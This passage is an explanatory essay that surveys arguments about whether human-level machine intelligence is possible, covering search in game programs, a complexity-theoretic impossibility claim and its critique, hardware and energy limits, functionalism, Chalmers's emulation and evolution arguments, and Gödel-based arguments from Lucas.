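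Choosing which lines to examine is so valuable because it reduces the number that is raised to a power. If a program can safely ignore all but three of the 35 moves at each turn, looking ten moves ahead means examining 3^10, or 59,049, positions, and a computer a thousand times faster can look six moves further. Some of this reduction requires no knowledge of chess. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique, skips moves that cannot affect the final choice, and at best cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, a program can examine every line about seven moves deep in three minutes, or nearly fourteen with perfect pruning. To go much deeper, it needs judgment about which moves are worth considering.

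Lighthill assumed that this judgment had to come from people, but DeepMind's AlphaZero program got it from computation. Müller (2024) explains in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the program uses both to grow a deep, selective search tree. The network starts by playing at random and learns from millions of games against itself, so nobody had to write a scoring formula for it. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, which has around 250 legal moves in a typical position.

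Developers can therefore use extra computing power not only to search slightly deeper but also to train the program, which improves its choice of moves and reduces the computation needed for every later search. Something similar has happened in theorem proving, Lighthill's own example. Varoquaux describes systems in which a language model proposes steps in a proof, a conventional program rejects the invalid ones, and the model learns from the rest. One of these, AlphaProof, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024.

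The combinatorial explosion still prevents exhaustive search. HackerNoon's *Othello Is Finally Solved* points out that programs with superhuman strength at chess and Go cannot solve those games. But people can't either, so human-level machine intelligence doesn't require solving them.

Nim, a children's game, is harder for learned judgment to handle. Players take turns removing counters from heaps, and the winning strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. Removing a single counter can turn a winning position into a losing one, so a position's resemblance to one the network has seen before helps very little. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* reports that programs trained in AlphaZero's way become competitive at Nim but miss the best move in many positions. Learned guidance seems to work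 best when similar situations call for similar actions. A more recent argument, which its proponents present as a mathematical proof, also depends mainly on whether human behaviour is regular enough for a machine to learn.

### A theorem about learning

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions. She can draw samples from a distribution *D*. Each sample is a pair made up of a situation *s* and something a person did in that situation. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that has at least a modest chance of satisfying

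Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours suitable in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the success rate of picking a behaviour at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten are suitable, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so a program that succeeds 1.1% of the time does better than chance. The margin ε can shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*.

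Beating random guessing is an extremely low bar for human-like behaviour, which is why the result sounds so strong. If Dr Ingenia can't do that, she can't produce a convincing imitation of a person.

The theorem is that her problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve every case of it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. When *n* is 100, *n*^3 steps is a million, while 2^*n* steps is about 10^30.

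The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies strings of binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that such problems are NP-hard, which means they are at least as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. In outline, the proof goes like this:

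1. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked on any distribution.
2. Give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as the behaviour.
3. If a perfect short program exists, the method will find one that beats chance, and testing it on new strings will confirm this.
4. If no short program beats chance, whatever the method finds will fail the test.
5. So the method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is believed to be impossible.

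Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". In an abstract on MathPsych, the website of the Society for Mathematical Psychology, they describe any AI systems built in the short run as "at best decoys". Their claim concerns the amount of computation required, unlike the claim that some human thought is not computable at all.

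Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the first step. The informal description defines *D* as a distribution of human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works on any distribution a program can sample quickly. A method that learned human behaviour might well fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, and that would not matter. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that no fast method can learn human behaviour.

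Guerzhoy argues that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics is unchanged, so the proof would also make learning those labels intractable, but neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. Human behaviour could also be replaced with an even simpler task, telling whether a picture is darker or lighter than a medium grey, which takes only a few lines of code.

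The underlying mistake is to treat the hardest cases of a problem as typical. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of a set of variables so that every condition on a list holds. SAT is hard in general, but a computer can quickly solve even very long lists if each condition involves at most two variables. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore requires examining that list. Human behaviour is also highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar.

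Van Rooij has responded to the point about arbitrary data by stressing that the proof covers only distributions that a program can sample quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this excludes far too little, because it still allows labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, whose output is designed to look random. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site for language scholars, says in its summary of a talk by van Rooij that learning is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers routinely make such assumptions, for example when they use convolution in image classifiers.

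Guerzhoy also considers a possible defence of the proof, that people can carry out algorithms and so human behaviour may include some of the unlearnable cases. But people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper, and the written steps could make the algorithm much easier to learn. If the training data leave those steps out, the problem is unfair in the same way as predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key, which nobody can learn to do, however intelligent they are.

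Children also seem to be a counterexample. A child learns language and manners from a limited sample of what other people do, which would be impossible if learning human behaviour were intractable. If children can do this because they are born with brains that suit the task, engineers could look for a similar head start, and the proof doesn't show how hard that would be to find. Evolution found one by trial and error, which Cotra estimated took 10^41 FLOP.

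A defender of the theorem could reply that Dr Ingenia has to reproduce behaviour that already exists, whereas evolution had nothing to match, because whatever behaviour it produced in humans became human behaviour. This distinction is reasonable if the goal is to imitate people. But human-level machine intelligence requires only the ability to do what people can do, and a machine could do a company's accounts well without doing them the way a person would.

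The theorem does count against the belief that any sufficiently general learning method must succeed if it has enough data. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. But to show that the computation is out of reach, the sceptic would need a minimum number of operations for a machine that deals with situations of the size people face. Even a repaired version of the theorem might not give that number, because the theorem describes how the required computation grows as problems get larger.

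### Whether chips have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, who in 2015 estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^21 FLOP/s, bases his argument on hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he says that people who forecast human-level AI forget that computation is physical. (He later said that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the text from his dictated thoughts.) His standard for human-level AI is higher than usual, because he thinks a machine that can do everything humans do must also be able to do physical work.

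His first premise is that moving data takes more resources than computing with it. A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and he says the resources needed to move them rise with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed for arithmetic but help less with movement. That is why a chip's larger memories are slower than its smaller ones, even when they use the same technology. He writes that manufacturers could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations a second, but they couldn't supply it with data fast enough to make it useful.

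A table in the computer scientist John Hennessy's *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* supports this premise. It lists the energy used by a 16-bit multiplication as 1.1 and the energy used to fetch data from memory outside the chip as 1,300 to 2,600, more than a thousand times as much. Chips can reduce the energy spent on fetching by reusing data. If a chip fetches a number once and uses it in a thousand multiplications, the fetch takes slightly more energy than the multiplications at the lower figure and about twice as much at the upper. AI companies reuse data partly by processing many users' requests together.

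Dettmers's second premise is that chips have almost stopped improving. He thinks the performance of graphics chips for their price peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from one-time improvements. For example, manufacturers moved from 16-bit numbers to eight-bit and then four-bit ones, which leaves few bits to remove. He expects improvements in how companies connect chips into larger systems to run out in 2026 or 2027.

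The third premise is that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. While chips were improving exponentially, developers could keep up this progress at a roughly steady cost. Without those improvements, their costs have to rise exponentially. Dettmers concludes that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He doesn't expect new ideas to compensate for the lost chip improvements, because he thinks most new ideas refine existing ones and the transformer is already close to the most efficient design that physics allows.

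Nvidia's chips partly support the second premise. The V100, released in 2017, performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the H100, released in 2022, performs up to 4 × 10^15 operations a second. That is a fortyfold increase, but a factor of two comes from using eight-bit numbers and another factor of two from a feature that skips some of the zeros, which leaves a factor of about ten. Since the H100 uses up to 700 watts and the V100 used 300, performance per watt rose roughly fourfold in five years. It is still improving, but a little more slowly than a doubling every two years.

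Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. According to the company's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his case, leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and systems answering users often use less than 10%. Training with four-bit numbers could save more computing power. Fu also argued that existing models understate what current hardware makes possible, because developers trained them on older hardware and had yet to make full use of clusters with more than 100,000 of the latest chips.

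The unused capacity is large, but at recent rates of growth it would soon be used up. Raising utilisation from 20% to a perfect 100% would multiply the available computation by five. The computation used for the largest training runs has been growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year, so this gain equals about fifteen months of growth. If four-bit training also doubled the speed, the combined tenfold gain would equal less than two years of growth. Much of the capacity is also wasted because processors are waiting for data, as one would expect from Dettmers's first premise. When Dettmers and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again emphasised the difficulty of moving data, and Fu emphasised how much performance developers were failing to use.

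Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini might be a sign that AI progress was levelling off. The evidence since then is against this. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, roughly the same pace as since 2024. His prediction about scaling is harder to judge, because the second year of his prediction doesn't end until December 2027 and some of the improvement may have come from better methods rather than larger training runs.

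Even if he is right about the hardware, his conclusion doesn't follow. He gives no estimate of how much computation human-level intelligence requires, so developers could reach that amount before scaling ends, or find a method that needs less. He comes close to allowing for this when he warns the largest AI companies that smaller rivals could overtake them through better research and software.

### Energy and the price of an hour's work

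The brain runs on 12 to 20 watts, and some sceptics argue that computers could never match it on a realistic supply of electricity. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate the power needed for a machine well above human level with the formula

power = *E* × *f* × *G* × *s*,

where *E* is the brain's power consumption, *f* is how many times less efficient computers are, *G* is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and *s* is how far it has to surpass them. Their best guess is

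12 watts × 2.7 × 10^14 × 8 million × 3 ≈ 8 × 10^22 watts.

In a more optimistic version, the machine has to surpass only one person and is a thousand times more efficient than a detailed brain simulation. The machine would still need about 10^13 watts, roughly eight times the generating capacity of the United States.

The value of *f* comes from the Blue Brain Project, which simulates brain tissue in great detail. Its computers used about 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in ten million neurons. The calculation contains two errors that make *f* too high. Eight hours is about 3 × 10^4 seconds, but Stiefel and Coggan use 3 × 10^5. A human-sized simulation at the same power per neuron would use 2.7 gigawatts, about 2 × 10^8 times the brain's 12 watts, but they use 9 × 10^8. Correcting both errors reduces *f* about fortyfold. The optimistic version then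 requires about 230 gigawatts, a fifth of American capacity, which is enormous but not impossible.

A more basic problem is that the argument measures the resources needed to copy brain tissue. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine doesn't have to reproduce the brain's structure, but they assume, without showing it, that the machine has to perform the same amount of computation and that no clever shortcut can reduce it. If Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is right, a single H100 is fast enough, and it uses 35 to 60 times as much power as a brain rather than trillions of times as much. The brain also shows that physics allows intelligence on 20 watts. Stiefel and Coggan agree that the barrier applies to present-day chips, and suggest building computers from organic molecules instead.

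Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, make a more careful argument about cost. Sanders had studied alternatives to the silicon transistor for his doctorate and was working at OpenAI. They estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, for no more than a human would cost, which they set at $25 an hour. They get this estimate by multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary events.

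Two of the ten events concern computing power. The paper gives a 16% chance that the cost of running the AI will fall below $25 an hour, and a 46% chance that industry will then build enough chips and power stations. If both were certain, the combined probability of all ten events would rise from 0.4% to about 5%, so computing power lowers the estimate a lot but is not the only reason it is low.

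The 16% depends heavily on their estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They allow for AI needing far more or far less than that. But they think current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and they expect it to improve by at most a factor of 100. Transistors need a certain voltage to switch cleanly between on and off, which limits how much energy designers can save by making them smaller.

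Suppose an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent and performs 10^15 useful operations a second. If matching a brain takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, it would require 300,000 chips and cost $750,000 an hour, or $7,500 after a hundredfold improvement. If it takes Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, one chip would be enough, at $2.50 an hour. With the first estimate, human-level AI would still cost 300 times as much as a worker paid $25 an hour after years of progress, while with the second it would cost a tenth as much today. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a figure near the pessimistic end of Carlsmith's range.

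Memory requirements could push the price up again. At one byte per synapse, the brain's connections would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s, which would cost more than $3,000 an hour. But those chips are fast enough to run 1,250 copies of the same mind at once, and if all the copies can share one set of connections, the price per copy returns to $2.50 an hour. Companies already spread the cost of running language models over many users in much the same way. This works only if there is enough demand for identical minds, and it would be less effective if each copy had to keep learning separately.

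The cost of running a machine matters most when someone wants to run many of them. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that a scenario in which AI systems operate large numbers of robots would not work if each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips. Even at one H100 each, a billion artificial workers would use 700 gigawatts, more than half of American generating capacity. The largest operational AI data centre in Epoch AI's data in September 2026, Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, enough for about 1.3 million H100s before allowing for cooling and other equipment.

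Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* makes a similar objection to the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 of 100-gigawatt computing clusters within about six years. It argues that this is wildly unrealistic and that the robot revolution will happen eventually but take decades at the very least. Growing from Colossus 2 to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030 would mean tripling the size of the largest site every year. Limited power supply could easily delay the replacement of most human workers for decades, but it is a much weaker reason to think that nobody will build the first machine that can do what a typical person can.

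## Arguments that thinking is computation and so can be built

Limits on chips and electricity affect what human-level machine intelligence would cost, but whether it is possible at all is a separate question. People who think it is possible usually argue that thought is computation and that machines can carry out any computation, so machines can think. Mathematicians have settled a good deal about which computations machines can carry out. The claim that thought is computation is harder to support, and optimists have argued for it in several ways.

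### Universality and the Church–Turing thesis

In 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer, Turing asked what a person can calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. He imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. A finite table of rules determines what it does next, given its current state and the symbol in front of it. Turing showed that one such machine can imitate any other if someone writes the other machine's table on its tape. He relied on this universality in 1950, and it is why one laptop can run both payroll and chess programs.

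The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything a person can work out by a step-by-step method. Nobody can strictly prove it, because "step-by-step method" is an informal idea. The main evidence is that Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others defined the idea in very different ways, and all their definitions cover exactly the same calculations. Some problems are outside these definitions. For example, Turing proved that no machine can tell, for every possible program, whether the program will ever stop.

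The Church–Turing thesis is about calculation by rules. A brain is a physical organ and may not follow rules in this sense, so the optimist needs the stronger claim that a computer can simulate every physical process as closely as anyone likes. If some natural process reliably revealed which programs stop, this claim about physics would be false, but the Church–Turing thesis would still hold, because a person with pencil and paper still couldn't get the answers by following rules.

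The physicist David Deutsch made the best-known case for the stronger claim in 1985, when he described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary computer can do whatever a quantum computer does, but sometimes only with an impractical amount of time or memory. To track 300 particles with two states each, it may have to store 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Few neuroscientists believe that thinking depends on such delicate quantum states, so a simulated brain probably wouldn't need nearly that much memory. But universality alone doesn't rule out such a requirement, because the concept assumes unlimited time and memory.

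### Functionalism

Functionalists think that what makes a state a pain or a belief is what causes it and what it causes, whatever material it occurs in. On this view, pain is roughly the state that injury produces and that leads a creature to wince, want it to stop and avoid what caused the injury in future. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who developed the view in the 1960s, pointed out that an octopus can presumably feel pain although its nervous system is very unlike ours. If so, pain can't simply be a particular kind of activity in human brain tissue. Functionalists therefore reject the objection that even a perfect simulation of a brain might not have a mind, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

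The argument for thinking machines then runs:

1. Having a mind is a matter of having states with the right causes and effects.
2. A suitably programmed computer can have states with those causes and effects.
3. So a suitably programmed computer can have a mind.

Functionalism is only a claim about what a mind is. Someone could accept it and still doubt that any program could produce the right causes and effects. To answer that doubt, the optimist has to return to the claim about physics. Other critics reject functionalism itself. Ned Block imagined the people of China each playing the part of a neuron by passing radio messages to one another, and he doubted that the whole system would feel anything. John Searle raised a similar objection about understanding. Putnam himself abandoned functionalism in the 1980s.

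Much of this matters less if human-level machine intelligence is an ability. If Block's radio operators could somehow give sound legal advice together, they would have that ability whether or not the system they formed felt anything.

### Physical symbol systems and neural networks

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the AI pioneers Newell and Simon were more specific about the kind of computation that thinking is. They proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system combines symbols, which are physical patterns that stand for things, into larger expressions, and it has processes that create, change and copy those expressions. In a chess program, the symbols stand for the pieces, an expression describes a position, and the processes make legal moves.

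Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including a person, would turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. They used "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. They offered this as a scientific hypothesis that evidence could overturn. Their evidence included programs that solved puzzles and proved theorems, and experiments that compared the programs' steps with what people said as they worked through similar problems.

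Neural networks made the hypothesis much harder to defend in its original form. A trained image classifier contains millions of numbers, and its designers chose none of them to represent a cat. If a symbol has to be a distinct item with its own meaning, these systems seem to do much intelligent work without symbols, which is evidence that intelligence doesn't require them.

A defender can reply that the networks run on digital computers, whose ones and zeros are symbols too. This reply saves the hypothesis only by reducing it to the claim that engineers can digitise intelligence. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, quoted in *Physical symbol system*, pointed out that if symbols and signals are the same thing, sufficiency is "a given, unless one is a dualist or some other sort of mystic".

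Many researchers took the hypothesis as a reason to write symbols and rules by hand, and that approach did badly. But symbols have returned, for example in the written working of reasoning models and the proofs of AlphaProof, and trained networks may also develop something like symbols internally. Even if Newell and Simon were wrong about the kind of computation, that would do little to weaken the broader idea that thought is computation, since a computer can run a neural network as well as a chess program.

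### Chalmers's argument from brain emulation

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to avoid saying what kind of process thinking is. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that engineers could copy the process without knowing:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

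"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. A machine is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Emulating a machine means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. A defeater is something that would stop people from using a capacity they had, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Some dualists deny that the brain is a machine, because they believe a non-physical mind influences it. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this version, and adds that engineers might be able to emulate even a non-physical influence. J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic to argue that the mind is not a machine.

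Other critics accept that the brain is a machine but deny that a computer could emulate it. Chalmers places Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose in this group. Chalmers replies that the artificial system doesn't have to be a computer. If Penrose is right that thinking uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce, engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. This is a fair defence of artificial intelligence, but it means giving up the claim that thinking is computation.

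Searle and Block object that an emulation might behave like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but for this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour, because a machine that produced the right outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

The weakest part of the argument is the phrase "before long". Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that a computer can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, which shows at most that an emulation is possible. He also points to the steady progress of neuroscience, but that is only a trend, and a slow one. Biologists still can't reliably emulate even the worm *C. elegans*. Chalmers defines "before long" as "within centuries". He thought the biggest obstacle was software, so he distrusted forecasts that extrapolate from hardware. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three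 decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument is the one Moravec had made with his octopus:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution works without foresight, so engineers who can plan ought to do better. A critic might deny that evolution produced intelligence unaided. Chalmers responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, which makes clear what the critic has to deny. A critic might also say that evolution depended on enormous luck, or on a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers thought the argument made only a reasonable initial case, given how many confident predictions about AI had already failed.

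Shulman and Bostrom (2012) showed in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the possibility of luck is a more serious problem than it looks. Suppose evolution eventually produces human-level intelligence on most planets with life, or suppose it does so on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where it happened. So we can't infer from our own existence which case is true, at least on the most obvious way of reasoning.

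Philosophers disagree about that way of reasoning. Imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that your room number is between 1 and 10. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist. All of them are in rooms 1 to 10 if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. This makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads before you see your room number. Seeing the number cancels that advantage, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

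The self-indication assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument. A universe where intelligence evolves easily contains far more observers like us, so easy evolution starts with an advantage of about 10^1000 to one. Hardly any biological evidence could outweigh that, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the assumption. It also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if we give that idea any positive probability to begin with.

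Under the self-sampling assumption, evidence about how easily intelligence evolves has to come from facts that our existence didn't guarantee. Our ancestors had to become intelligent for us to be here, but octopuses didn't. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system, but octopuses evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too. One called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, are another example of intelligence. The evolution of a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system therefore doesn't seem to require extraordinary luck.

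The evidence from animals doesn't show that the earliest or latest steps toward human intelligence were easy. All these lineages inherited nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom took to have evolved only once. (Biologists have since debated whether comb jellies evolved theirs separately, which would support the optimistic case.) The shared ancestor may also have had some lucky feature that made its brain easy to extend. Nor does any animal show that the step from a crow to a human is easy, and Shulman lists that step in a set of slides as one that could be hard. But the lack of a second species at our level isn't strong evidence that the step is hard, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following.

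The date of human evolution gives another clue. Suppose evolution needed *n* lucky steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. Among the rare planets where all *n* happen in time, the chance that they are finished as early as they were here is roughly

(4.5 / 5.6)^*n*,

since the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have had about 1.1 billion habitable years left. For seven steps this is about 21%, and for twenty it is about 1%. Hundreds of lucky steps are therefore very unlikely, and there was probably no more than one in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the calculation puts no limit on how unlikely a single step was. One step with odds of 10^1000 to one against it would fit the dates perfectly well.

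Even if evolution didn't need much luck, engineers might not be able to match it. Shulman and Bostrom considered rerunning a billion years of evolution on a computer in one year, with 10^25 neurons alive at a time. Their inputs imply a speed of 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s, though they give the lower end as 10^31. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would be too slow by a factor of more than 10^13. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would save five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. If it doesn't save enough, the optimist has to assume that people will find a method that needs less computation, and evolution's success is not evidence that they will.

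### Deutsch's missing theory

In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, Deutsch argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be possible because computation is universal. In the version on the Oxford Martin School's website, he says that some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate anything physical objects do, given enough time and memory. On this argument, some program must be able to think, because brains are physical objects. He also wrote that attempts to create AGI had made no progress whatever in six decades.

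Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) suggests that Deutsch hardly needed his universality theorem, since it is natural to assume that a machine can do what a brain does. That assumption is enough if "machine" includes any device that engineers might build. But Deutsch needs the theorem because his conclusion is about programs.

Deutsch's scepticism comes from his view of intelligence. He thinks people's ability to create new explanations is different in kind from anything else a program does. A programmer writing a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter can specify the correct output for every input. Nobody can do that for a program meant to explain dark matter, because anyone who could specify the correct output would already have the explanation. Deutsch concluded that researchers first need a philosophical theory of how minds create knowledge. He compared hoping for AGI without one to expecting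 skyscrapers to fly if they are built tall enough, which is almost the opposite of Moravec's comparison with the shingle.

In a later talk at Trinity College, Cambridge, he said that AGI was inevitable but very hard to achieve, and that there was no sign it was imminent. He also said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

Deutsch is right that knowing a program exists doesn't help anyone find it, but his claim that the search requires a theory is much weaker. Evolution produced people who create explanations, and no theory of knowledge guided it. Engineers can also specify a test without specifying the answer. AlphaZero's developers programmed in the rules for who wins but not which moves to play, and a program can check a mathematical proof that no human has thought of. Deutsch could answer that no automatic test exists for a good explanation of dark matter. That would be a difficulty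 for current training methods, but it doesn't show that trial and error can't find a program that creates explanations.

### Hassabis and LeCun on generality

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that humans seem general to themselves but are specialised, and that they are terrible at chess compared with machines. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that human brains and today's large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines", which could in theory learn anything computable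 with enough time, memory and data. He was more impressed by people's invention of chess than by their weakness at playing it.

Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues answered at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but argue that it wouldn't matter if they were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of the problems that exist.

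A simple count supports them. There are 2^(2^100) ways to assign a yes or no answer to every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts, and 2^100 is about 10^30. A brain that stores 10^15 bits has at most 2^(10^15) states, so it can represent almost none of these assignments. But the same is true of any computer anyone could build, and most of the assignments are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn.

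Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't establish much either, because a PDP-10 with unlimited memory and time is also universal, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. People stand out because they learn a wide range of useful things quickly, and Goldfeder and colleagues would rather measure that directly, by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Neither side denies that a machine could match people at the things people do, so they disagree mostly about what "general" means.

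Universality held for the computers of 1950 as much as for those of 2026, so Hassabis's views on timing must rest on something else. In January 2026 he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026), and The Decoder later reported that he thought AGI possible within five years. Deutsch, who relies on universality even more heavily, saw no sign of AGI. Both could be right about universality.

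## Arguments that thinking is more than computation

Universality guarantees that a computer can carry out any computation, but that doesn't show that a computer can match human intelligence if thinking involves something else. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose both tried to prove from mathematical logic that it does, though Lucas still expected machines to outdo people at almost everything. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue instead that the brain is too complex for anyone to model, and they expect machines to fail at ordinary conversation.

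### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, all so exact that a machine can check every step. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, has axioms such as "zero does not come after any number". A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers unproved. In outline:

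1. Give every formula and every proof a code number, as a computer does when it stores text. Facts about what the system can prove then become facts about numbers.
2. Use the code to build a sentence G, about numbers, that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G.
3. Suppose the system did prove G. The system could then confirm that this proof exists by checking its code number, which would amount to proving that G is false. The system would be inconsistent.
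4. So a consistent system has no proof of G. That is just what G states, so G is true.

Adding G to the axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own. Gödel's second theorem gives a more natural example of an unprovable truth, since no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that no machine can be a complete model of a mind:

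1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows definite rules, so a formal system can prove everything the machine can produce, and nothing more.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a sentence G that the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and is not that machine.
5. The same is true of every machine, so the human mind is not a machine.

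An engineer might try to repair the machine by programming it to construct its own G, add it as an axiom, and repeat this forever. Lucas replied that a finite rule still generates the endless list of new axioms, so the repaired machine has its own formal system, with a new G that its repairs don't cover. Adding a random-number generator doesn't help either if the generator only chooses among steps that the rules allow.

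Turing had dismissed such victories as petty, because some other machine could always produce the sentence the first one missed. Lucas answered that he was asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior. Anyone who thinks they are the same has to name one machine that does everything a mind does, and Lucas can then look for the sentence that machine misses.

### Whether people can see that G is true

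The third step is the weakest. For an arbitrary machine, a person can prove only that *if* its system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, the person must know that the system is consistent. Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

Telling whether a formal system is consistent can be extremely hard, as Koellner (2018) shows with an example in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. The example adds the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, a long enough calculation would reveal this, and the system would be inconsistent. If it is true, the system is consistent. Anyone who could tell whether the system is consistent could therefore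 settle the Riemann hypothesis, a problem for which the Clay Institute offers a million dollars.

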